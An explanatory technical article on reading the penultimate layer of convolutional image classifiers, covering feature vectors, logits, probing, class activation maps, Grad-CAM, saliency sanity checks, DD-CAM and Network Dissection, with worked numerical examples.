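# Reading the Penultimate Layer of an Image Classifier: What Its Activations Encode, and Whether They Explain or Vouch for Its Answers

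## The penultimate layer and three questions about it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which process the picture through a long series of simple numerical operations called layers. Training on labelled photographs sets the layers' adjustable numbers, called weights. The penultimate layer produces a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the last layer converts that list into a score for each class. The numbers in the list are the penultimate layer's activations, and the complete list for one image is that image's feature vector, or z.

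People want to read the feature vector largely because a classifier can give right answers based on the wrong evidence. The review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a model that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow that wolves usually stand on, and another that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Snow and rulers are spurious features, meaning they correlate with a class in the training data but are not part of the object. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered up parts of medical images, found that networks can rely on irrelevant regions, and that in glaucoma detection the performance figures did not reveal this.

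### From pixels to a feature vector

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, is simple enough to follow from end to end. It takes a colour photograph cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer is a convolution, which slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where that part of the image resembles the pattern of weights. Each filter's sums form a grid called a feature map, and a filter together with its map is called a channel, or unit. The first layer has 64 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time, so each map has 112 × 112 values.

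Early maps are often easy to interpret. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, passes a photograph of a cat through a small network and plots the sixth of the 32 channels in the first layer. That channel appears to respond to diagonal edges, though another training run could put a different pattern there. Later layers apply the same operation to the maps of earlier layers, so their filters respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. Between convolutions, a step called a ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. ResNets also group their layers into blocks, and each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Kaiming He and colleagues found that these shortcuts make very deep networks much easier to train.

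As the image moves through ResNet-50, the maps get smaller and more numerous: 56 × 56 values in 256 channels, then 28 × 28 in 512, 14 × 14 in 1,024, and finally 7 × 7 in 2,048. Global average pooling then replaces each 7 × 7 map with the mean of its 49 values, and the 2,048 means are the feature vector. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this kind of pooling because it has no weights to fit and sums over positions, so an object can shift within the frame without much effect. An activation therefore records how strongly a unit responded on average, but not where. A map with 49 in one cell and 0 everywhere else has the same mean as a map with 1 in every cell. The grid before pooling still holds the positions, and it can serve as the basis of a heat map because the class score is also the mean of scores computed at each location, as Karjauv (2026) explains in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*.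 A ReLU comes just before the pooling, so no entry of the feature vector is negative, and a zero means that the unit responded nowhere in the image.

Alain (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at successive depths of ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and found that the classes became steadily more separable with depth. By the penultimate layer, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell the classes apart.

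Papers differ in what they call "penultimate." *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) uses the word for the class scores, which come one step after the feature vector. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (2021) uses it for the activations that the last layer multiplies by its weights, which is the meaning used below.

### From the feature vector to an answer

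The final linear layer, often called the head, has one weight per unit for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each unit's activation by that class's weight for the unit, adds the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the class's logit. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which He and colleagues trained it.

A toy network with three units, two classes and no biases shows the arithmetic. Let the feature vector be z = (3, 1, 0), the cat weights (1, 0.2, −0.5) and the dog weights (0.2, 1, 0.5). Then

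cat logit = 1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.2

dog logit = 0.2 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.6

Each product is the unit's contribution to that logit. Unit 1 contributes 3 of the cat logit's 3.2. Unit 3 contributes nothing to either class because its activation is zero, even though its weights differ.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

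cat probability = exp(3.2) / (exp(3.2) + exp(1.6)) ≈ 0.83

The largest of these probabilities, here 83% for cat, is the network's softmax confidence. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to both logits would not change the probabilities.

For this reason, a logit and a probability can give different impressions of the same unit. Unit 2 adds 0.2 to the cat logit, which suggests mild evidence for a cat, but it adds 1.0 to the dog logit. Setting the unit to zero, or ablating it, lowers the cat logit to 3.0 but raises the cat probability to 92%. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* found a similar effect in an elephant photograph whose three top-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Maps of the evidence for each logit looked much alike, but the maps made after softmax differed and showed that the ears separated the chosen kind from the others.

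The last step can be read exactly because it is only this addition. A unit's share of a logit depends only on its own activation and weight, so anyone can list ResNet-50's 2,048 contributions to "tabby cat", sort them, and check that they and the bias add up to the logit. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding small sets of units that suffice for a prediction, sorts architectures by whether units contribute independently. They do in ResNet-50, but they interact in the older VGG networks, where several further layers with ReLUs follow the convolutions.

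A single ReLU shows how interaction between inputs makes their contributions hard to separate. Suppose a unit computes a − b and replaces a negative result with zero. If a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 0. Ablating a leaves it at 0, so a seems to have no effect. But if b is ablated first, the output becomes 1, all of it due to a. So a has no fixed share of the output, and ResNet-50 has 49 convolutional layers, with ReLUs among them, before the final sum. Those layers also do nearly all the computation. He et al. report 3.8 billion multiply-adds per image for the whole network, and the final layer, with its 2,048 × 1,000 weights, accounts for about two million of them, or 0.05%. A table of contributions is therefore a complete account of a very small part of the computation. It attributes the cat score to particular units but doesn't show what those units respond to or why they responded to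 this photograph.

Even in the last layer, the sum explains logits better than it explains decisions. Suppose cat's logit exceeds dog's by 1.6, and two units each add 1.0 to that lead. Ablating either one leaves cat ahead by 0.6, so neither looks necessary. Ablating both puts dog ahead by 0.4 and changes the decision.

### Direction and length

A feature vector is also an arrow in a space with one axis per unit, and so is each class's list of weights. This gives a second way to write a logit, which Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) use in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*:

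logit = (length of the weight vector) × (length of the feature vector) × (cosine of the angle between them)

Length here means the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares. For z = (3, 1, 0) it is √10, about 3.16. Some methods use the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, which is 4 for this z. Both weight vectors in the example have length 1.14. The feature vector lies 27 degrees from the cat weights and 64 degrees from the dog weights, and 1.14 × 3.16 × cos 27° gives the cat logit of 3.2.

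Since the two weight vectors are equally long, only the angle determines which class the network predicts. This is roughly true of real networks too. Pearce and colleagues measured the final layers of several trained classifiers and found weight vectors of similar length, small biases, and directions spread fairly evenly, apart from some clustering among related classes such as dog breeds. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* accordingly treats each weight vector as a prototype of its class that the network compares with an image's features.

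Changing the length of the feature vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, which widens or narrows the gaps between them. The table lists the example's feature vector, two rescaled copies of it, and two other vectors.

| Feature vector | Length | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 3.16 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 83% |
| (6, 2, 0), doubled | 6.32 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 96% |
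| (1.5, 0.5, 0), halved | 1.58 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 69% |
| (4, 2, 0) | 4.47 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 83% |
| (√5, √5, 0) | 3.16 | 2.68 | 2.68 | 50% |

Doubling or halving z changes the confidence, but the predicted class is still cat. In *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, Beggas (2026) proves more generally that in a head without biases, scaling z up never changes the predicted class, and it always concentrates the probabilities further unless the logits are all equal. The proof does not use the true label, so the result also holds when the prediction is wrong. If the photograph in the example shows a dog, doubling z raises the network's confidence in the wrong class from 83% to 96%.

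Pearce and colleagues point out that feature length acts like the "temperature" in temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident networks associated with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The correction divides all logits by one number T, chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit known answers better. Halving z has the same effect as setting T to 2. But an engineer picks a single T for all images, while feature length varies from image to image.

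Biases do not scale with z, so the length of z can also affect which class is predicted. If dog has a bias of 1, the original vector still yields cat, by 3.2 to 2.6, but the halved vector yields dog, by 1.8 to 1.6. The biases that Pearce and colleagues measured were small, so such reversals should occur only when the top scores are close.

The bottom two rows of the table show that a feature vector's length does not measure confidence. The vector (√5, √5, 0) is as long as the original, but it points midway between the two classes and gives 50%. The vector (4, 2, 0) is 41% longer than the original and gives the same 83%, because the added (1, 1, 0) raises both logits by 1.2 and softmax depends only on their difference. Beggas calls the set of all such changes, which leave the class probabilities the same, the head's invisible subspace. In ResNet-50 it has at least 1,049 dimensions, because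 the feature vector has 2,048 coordinates and a thousand logits have at most 999 independent differences. How much the feature vectors of actual photographs vary along those dimensions has to be measured.

### Encoded, used, reliable

Invisible variation is one reason to separate three questions that discussions of internal activations often conflate. The first is what the activations encode, meaning which properties of the image someone could read off them. The second is what the network uses, meaning which changes to the activations would change its output. The third is whether the size of the activations signals that the answer is reliable. A positive answer to one question does not settle the other two.

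Researchers usually test whether activations encode a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations for many images, while leaving the network unchanged. The property need not be one of the network's classes. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover an object's typical colour from the activations for greyscale images, and that the object's identity only partly explains this. The penultimate layer seems to contain a good deal of information that the class scores lose. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared the two as inputs to new classification tasks across 16 networks, and the penultimate layer gave better results in nearly every case.

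A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the probe may be too simple or the examples too few. A representation can also carry information about a property that no probe could recover. Su and Zhang (2026) construct such a case in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a paper on auditing a benchmark for drone video. In their example, a number M is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the representation stores only M squared. The representation carries information about M because it determines M's size, but no probe can recover the sign.

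Finding out whether a classifier uses a property requires a different kind of test. Su and Zhang define a classifier as using a property if intervening to change that property changes the classifier's output. They give a small example of a property that is perfectly readable but unused. A representation stores two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M without error, but M has no effect on the output.

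The cat-and-dog network can do the same. Suppose cats photographed indoors give (3, 1, 0) and cats photographed outdoors give (4, 2, 0). A probe that checks whether the first two activations add up to more than 5 would separate indoor from outdoor pictures every time, but the cat probability is 83% in both cases. The two units each have a large effect on the output, and neither is an "outdoors unit" on its own. Their sum encodes the setting, and raising both by the same amount, as happens outdoors, doesn't change the output.

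*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, attributes the gap to how researchers build probes. They train the network first, then train the probe on the network's frozen activations. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations correlate with a property, but it cannot show that the network uses that property to make predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this on language models by removing information from their representations and observing how the predictions changed. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to which information the predictions depended on.

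Evidence of use therefore has to come from changing something, and the penultimate layer is an unusually good place to do it. Ablating a unit there lowers each logit by exactly that unit's contribution, because no later layer remains to react. When a unit in an earlier layer is ablated, the reaction of later layers can hide the effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on language models in which later components partly compensated for ablated ones, by amounts that varied from input to input. It also cautions that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, which is true of the penultimate layer too. In the toy network, ablating unit 1 leaves z = (0, 1, 0) and flips the answer to dog, with 69% confidence, so the network depends on unit 1 for this image. But the ablation doesn't show whether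 unit 1 responds to whiskers or to sofas. If it responds to sofas, the classifier has a problem that a table of contributions would not reveal.

Reliability is how often the answers are right, and only a comparison with the truth over many images can establish it. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that deep networks are frequently overconfident, so answers given with a softmax confidence of 83% may be right less than 83% of the time. Feature length affects that confidence, but nothing in the algebra ties length to correctness. If long vectors do accompany correct answers, the link must come from how training has shaped the features. For instance, filters may respond weakly to objects unlike any in the training set, in which case a short vector would be a warning sign. Even then, feature length might reveal only some failures. It could flag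 a photograph of a teapot given to a cat-and-dog classifier, which has no right answer available, yet miss a dog mistaken for a cat, where the right answer was among the options.

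## Class activation maps: dividing a class score over the image

When the head is a single linear layer, one can use the feature maps just before global average pooling to divide a class's logit exactly among the locations in the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced this method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) and called the result a class activation map (CAM).

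The derivation only swaps the order of two sums. Let f_k(x, y) be the value of unit k's feature map at location (x, y), w_k the class's weight for that unit, and Z the number of locations. Leaving out the bias,

logit = Σ_k w_k × [(1/Z) Σ_xy f_k(x, y)] = (1/Z) Σ_xy M(x, y)

where M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

M is the class activation map. Its value at a location is the sum of all units' activations there, each multiplied by the class's weight for that unit. The logit is the average of these values over all locations. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which changes the map's scale but not its pattern. They also set the biases to zero and report that this had little or no effect on accuracy.

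Take two units whose feature maps are 2 × 2 grids, and a class with weights 2 and 0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1's feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2's feature map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Class activation map | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

The head receives only the two means and computes 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The class map also has a mean of 2.5, but it shows that the top left supplies 80% of the score. Software usually enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map. Each class has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues show a "dome" map that covers the round upper part and a "palace" map that covers the flat lower part.

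### Locating objects without location labels

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the maps fall on the objects they are supposed to explain. They replaced the last layers of three classifiers (AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet) with a convolution, average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained each network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The training labels named the class but gave no location. To turn a map into a box, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Each network made five guesses per photograph, and a guess had to get both the class and the box right.

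The modified GoogLeNet failed on 43.0% of the validation photographs. An older method, which uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, failed on 50.6% with the original GoogLeNet. With extra rules for choosing boxes, the class activation maps had an error of 37.1% on the separate test set, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet and 26.7% for a GoogLeNet that were both trained on hand-drawn boxes. The modification raised GoogLeNet's top-five error in plain classification from 11.3% to 13.2%.

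So the feature maps and final weights contain a good deal of information about where objects are, although nobody labelled the locations. This result shows what the activations encode, but it tests explanations less directly, because maps score well for covering the object. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, a correct map of its evidence would cover the snow and be scored as a mistake.

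### Grad-CAM

Class activation maps require average pooling followed by one linear layer, which is why Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild their networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues removed that requirement in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Their method uses gradients in place of the final weights:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class, and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every value in those maps. The gradient is the rate at which the logit rises as that value rises.
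3. Average the gradients over all locations in each map. This gives one weight per unit.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative totals with zero.

With average pooling and a single linear layer, this gives the class activation map divided by Z. Raising one cell of unit k's map by a small amount raises the unit's mean by 1/Z of that amount and the logit by w_k/Z of it. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z at every location, and so is the average in step 3. In the 2 × 2 example, the two weights become 0.5 and 0.125, and the map holds 2 and 0.5, compared with 8 and 2 in the class activation map. The constant factor disappears when the software scales the colours.

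Step 4 deletes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that skipping it raised the error in locating objects with a single guess from 59.7% to 75.0%. But when the step is included, the remaining values no longer average to the logit, so the map doesn't fully account for the score.

In networks with more complicated heads, averaging the gradients can also give credit to the wrong place. Suppose a head uses only the top-left cell of a unit's 2×2 map and multiplies it by 2. The four gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.5. If the unit also has an activation of 4 in the bottom-right cell, Grad-CAM gives that cell a value of 2, even though the head does not use it. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found this kind of error in a trained VGG-like classifier. They built it so that it could not use the lower part of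 the image, but most CAM-type methods could still assign positive scores there. Averaging does not cause this error in ResNet-50's last layer, because the gradient there is the same at every position.

Maps of this kind can still expose a badly trained classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using photographs from an image search engine. It did well on photographs from the same source but scored only 82% on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training photographs were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%. A highlighted face might also have meant that the network was using age or expression, but the skewed training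 set and the effect of correcting it make gender the likely explanation.

### The image area behind one cell

A bright cell also gives only a rough location for the evidence. ResNet-50's final grid has 7 × 7 cells, so each one covers a 32 × 32 patch of the enlarged heat map. The cell's activation depends on a far larger area, because the convolution and pooling steps before it bring in neighbouring values. Over all of ResNet-50's layers, that area grows to more than 400 pixels wide, while the photograph is only 224. In principle, almost any pixel can affect almost any cell, though nearby pixels usually have more influence. In the 2 × 2 example, the 8 in the top left shows where the network held the evidence just before pooling, but something elsewhere in the photograph may have helped to produce it.

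One way round this is to change the pixels and watch the output. Prediction difference analysis, the method of *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, does so by sliding a small window across the photograph, typically 10 × 10 pixels. At each position it replaces the pixels in the window with ten random samples that would fit the surrounding pixels, and averages the class probability over the ten altered images. The relevance of the window is

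log₂ [p / (1 − p)] − log₂ [q / (1 − q)]

where p is the class's probability for the original photograph and q is the average for the altered ones. If hiding a window lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the relevance is 2. A negative value means that the window counted against the class. Each pixel's final value is an average over all the windows that contain it.

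As a side effect, sampling from the surroundings gives little relevance to any patch that its neighbours predict well, because the samples look much like the original. The method is also slow. One photograph took 20 minutes on AlexNet and 70 on VGG, whereas a class activation map needs only one run of the network.

### What the predictions fix

Another problem is that the classifier's predictions don't determine even an exact class activation map. Adding any vector v to the final weights of every class raises every logit by v · z. Softmax is unaffected by a shift shared by all logits, so the predictions stay the same, but every class's map gains the term Σ_k v_k f_k(x, y).

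Suppose the class in the 2 × 2 example is "cat", and "dog" has weights 1 and 1. The table shows both classes' maps before and after adding (0, 3) to both sets of weights. The other two cells are always zero.

| | Top left | Bottom right | Logit (mean of four cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, weights (2, 0.5) | 8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Dog, weights (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cat minus dog | 4 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Cat, new weights (2, 3.5) | 8 | 14 | 5.5 |
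| Dog, new weights (1, 4) | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Cat minus dog, new weights | 4 | −2 | 0.5 |

Both networks give "cat" a probability of 62% for this image, and their probabilities match on every other image too. But the brightest part of the cat map is at the top left in the first network and at the bottom right in the second. Only the difference between the cat and dog maps is the same in both networks, and it shows that the top left favours cat over dog while the bottom right favours dog.

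Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the image to all logits does not change any prediction. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check that rewrote a random ten-class head in 100 equivalent ways, each time adding a common vector and changing the coordinates of the features. Over 1,000 feature vectors, no probability moved by more than about 3 parts in 10¹⁴, which is rounding error.

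*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that heat maps can be manipulated without changing a network's probabilities. Lerma and Lucas took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet, summed the activations in the top-left cell of its final pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every logit. Because every logit shifted by the same amount, the probabilities did not change, but Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits highlighted the top-left corner whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the softmax probabilities stayed the same.

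It is less clear how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. Lerma and Lucas think such a distortion could arise unintentionally, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not penalize it. By the same argument, the loss does not favor it either. If the final layer starts from small random weights, ordinary gradient descent should leave the part that all classes share small, so an accidental distortion as large as their deliberate one seems unlikely. A simple precaution is to subtract the average of all the class maps from each one, which cancels anything they have in common.

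Computing Grad-CAM from probabilities instead of logits has a similar effect. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before negative values are cut off, the softmax version for class c is

p_c × Σ_k p_k × (map of c − map of k)

where k runs over the other classes and p is the softmax probability. The map is built entirely from differences, and the most probable rivals weigh most. In the cat-and-dog example it holds 0.94 in the top left and −0.47 in the bottom right, with either set of weights. The drawback is that all the products of probabilities shrink towards zero as the network approaches certainty. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally prefer softmax scores, but allow that Grad-CAM may work better with logits for this reason.

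In the elephant photograph described earlier, prediction difference analysis singled out the ears only when applied to the softmax probabilities. The logit maps suggest why the network scored all three kinds of elephant highly, while the probability maps suggest why it chose one of them over the closest alternatives. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the correct answer and parts of its body counted against it. The paper suggests that the white body was evidence for the second-placed class, white wolf. A map of the cockatoo logit alone might not show this effect.

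### Randomising the network

These heat maps are a kind of saliency map, the general name for a picture of which parts of an image matter to a classifier's output. They are persuasive partly because they tend to highlight the object, where a person would look too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of whether the maps depend on the trained network at all.

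In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They randomised their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned about digits or clothes should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

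| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the logit to each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by averaged gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values; the second method averages them along a path from a blank image | Mixed: signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

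Guided backpropagation failed because it produced nearly the same picture of a bird whether the network had trained or random weights. The picture closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. In the mixed cases, the bird's outline remained visible through several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class soon bore no relation to the original. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. If the background is black, with pixel values of zero, the product there is zero whatever the weights are, so the object's shape always shows. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues confirmed that the multiplication carries the image's structure into the map, and found that conclusions from images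 do not transfer directly to text.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using several measures. On one of them, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

The simplest class activation map shows why some similarity should survive randomisation. If random numbers replace the weights 2 and 0.5 in the 2 × 2 example, the feature maps stay the same, so the new class map can still differ from zero only in the top left and the bottom right. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version: when the layers above are random, places with large activations are still likely to contribute most to the output. Shortcuts add to the effect by carrying signal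 around a random layer. After the researchers randomised one late convolution in ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, much of the signal bypassed it and the logits still correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should change little.

Binder and colleagues also show that the sanity check is biased towards noise. Any two maps of random dots differ, so such maps score very well while explaining nothing. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in the sanity check. They recommend using the check as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect a map at all, and advise against using it to rank methods.

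Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the choice of images. If a picture contains one centred object and little else, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object, and even a good method would give similar maps for both. They therefore made pictures in which two objects appeared side by side and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant object with a trained ResNet-18, but both objects with a random network. So the method does depend on the weights when the task makes trained and random networks respond to different parts of the image. Yona and Greenfeld still worry that a carefully run check excludes too few methods to be of much use, and they do not conclude that guided backpropagation is a good explanation.

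Researchers still use the check. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, applied it to 40 photographs from four apple classes. Randomising only the final classifier reduced the correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39, and also randomising deeper layers brought it below 0.2. Maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, still correlated at 0.75 and 0.81 after the first two stages. The study treats this as a partial failure and warns readers to discount SmoothGrad's better scores for pointing at diseased spots. This is a sensible use of the test given the arguments of Binder and colleagues, because the result casts doubt on SmoothGrad but isn't taken as proof that Grad-CAM is reliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

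*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) fixes some of the failures by comparing classes. It uses the gradients of all the logits, so the classes in effect compete for each pixel. With this change, gradient × input passes the sanity checks.

### A minimal set of units

All the maps so far add up evidence from every unit. DD-CAM, by Khadka and colleagues, instead searches for a small set of units that preserves the predicted class when all the others are set to zero. The goal is a "1-minimal" set, where removing any single unit changes the prediction.

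The search comes from delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find which part of an input makes a program crash. Suppose there are eight units, and the prediction needs only units 2 and 4. Switching off units 1 to 4 changes the prediction, but switching off units 5 to 8 does not, so the algorithm discards 5 to 8. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the prediction, so it tries single units and discards unit 1, and later unit 3. The search stops with units 2 and 4 because switching off either one changes the prediction.

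Testing groups this way is useful when units interact, as in VGG. They don't interact in ResNet-50, so Khadka and colleagues test each unit there once, in order. This shortcut doesn't always produce a 1-minimal set, although they state that it does. Suppose units A and B each add 1 to cat's lead over dog, and unit C subtracts 1.5, leaving a lead of 0.5. Removing A would make dog win, so A stays, and B stays for the same reason. Removing C raises the lead to 2, so C goes, but now either A or B could be removed too. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed would fix this.

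To draw the heat map, DD-CAM switches off each unit in the final set in turn, measures how far the class's logit falls, and uses that drop to weight the unit's feature map. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would not change which units are chosen, because that choice depends only on which class wins. It could change the weights in the heat map, because they come from a single class's logit.

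Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other CAM-type methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. They grouped the networks into three families and used six measures of quality, and DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Its margins were small for networks like ResNet-50. When only the highlighted part of the photograph remained, average confidence fell by 0.139 with DD-CAM and by 0.153 with Grad-CAM. DD-CAM also took about 64 times as long to run. The gap in confidence loss was much larger for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of interacting patches. Their average confidence fell by 0.083 with DD-CAM and by 0.785 with Grad-CAM.

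They also tested the maps on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the disease. They measured overlap as the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the total area the two covered. DD-CAM scored 0.263, the next best method 0.181, and Grad-CAM 0.060. But DD-CAM's precision was only 0.307, so more than two thirds of what it highlighted lay outside the boxes. Like Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this test measures agreement with people. If a classifier relied on something else in the X-ray, a faithful map should disagree with the radiologists' boxes.

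A sufficient set can also omit units that contributed to the network's decision. If a unit for ears and a unit for whiskers would each be enough for "cat", a minimal set contains only one of them, and the order of testing determines which. The heat map leaves out the other, even though it contributed to the original score. The set also tends to exclude units that favour a rival class, since removing them only widens the predicted class's lead over that rival. The heat map is cleaner than an ordinary class activation map partly because it omits evidence that the network used.

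## Network Dissection: naming units and switching them off

A class activation map shows where a classifier found evidence for a class, but not what the units behind the map respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to name units automatically. It compares the places where a unit responds strongly with regions labelled as snow, wheels, brick and so on. The procedure has five steps:

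1. Collect labelled images. The researchers merged five datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.
2. Run all the images through the network and find the unit's threshold, the value that its feature map exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image's labels, and mark the region above the threshold.
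4. For each concept, divide the area that the marked regions share with the concept by the area that either of them covers. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Name the unit after its highest-scoring concept. If the score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

Suppose the collection has three photographs, and areas are in grid cells.

| | Snow | Marked region | Shared | Covered by either |
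|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Snowy roof | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| White wall | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

The unit's IoU with snow is 3/13, or 0.23. Network Dissection adds up the areas before dividing, so the missed snow on the roof and the false alarm on the wall both lower the score.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit marks as much area as the concept covers, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the marked area lies on the concept. This is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the images would score about 0.0025. A "snow detector" therefore favours snow but may also respond to much else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

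The procedure also ignores the weaker 99.5% of a unit's activations, although average pooling includes them. It can only assign names from its list. For example, people described one AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the closest match in Broden was "crosswalk".

### How many units get a name

The researchers checked the automatic names on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. People had agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. Raters saw the image patches that most activated each of these 194 units, and accepted the automatic name for 71% of the units and a name written by a person for 91%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that raters accepted 75% of the automatic names for objects but only 39% of those for textures.

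Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a revised procedure to a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They raised the share of marked locations to 1% and replaced human labels with those of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network had developed object detectors even though its training labels named only scenes.

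One of them, unit 150, had an IoU of just 0.09 with airplanes. Yet a cut-off on its peak activation separated ImageNet's airplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%. A useful detector can therefore have a low IoU, since the maps are coarse and the segmentation network makes many mistakes.

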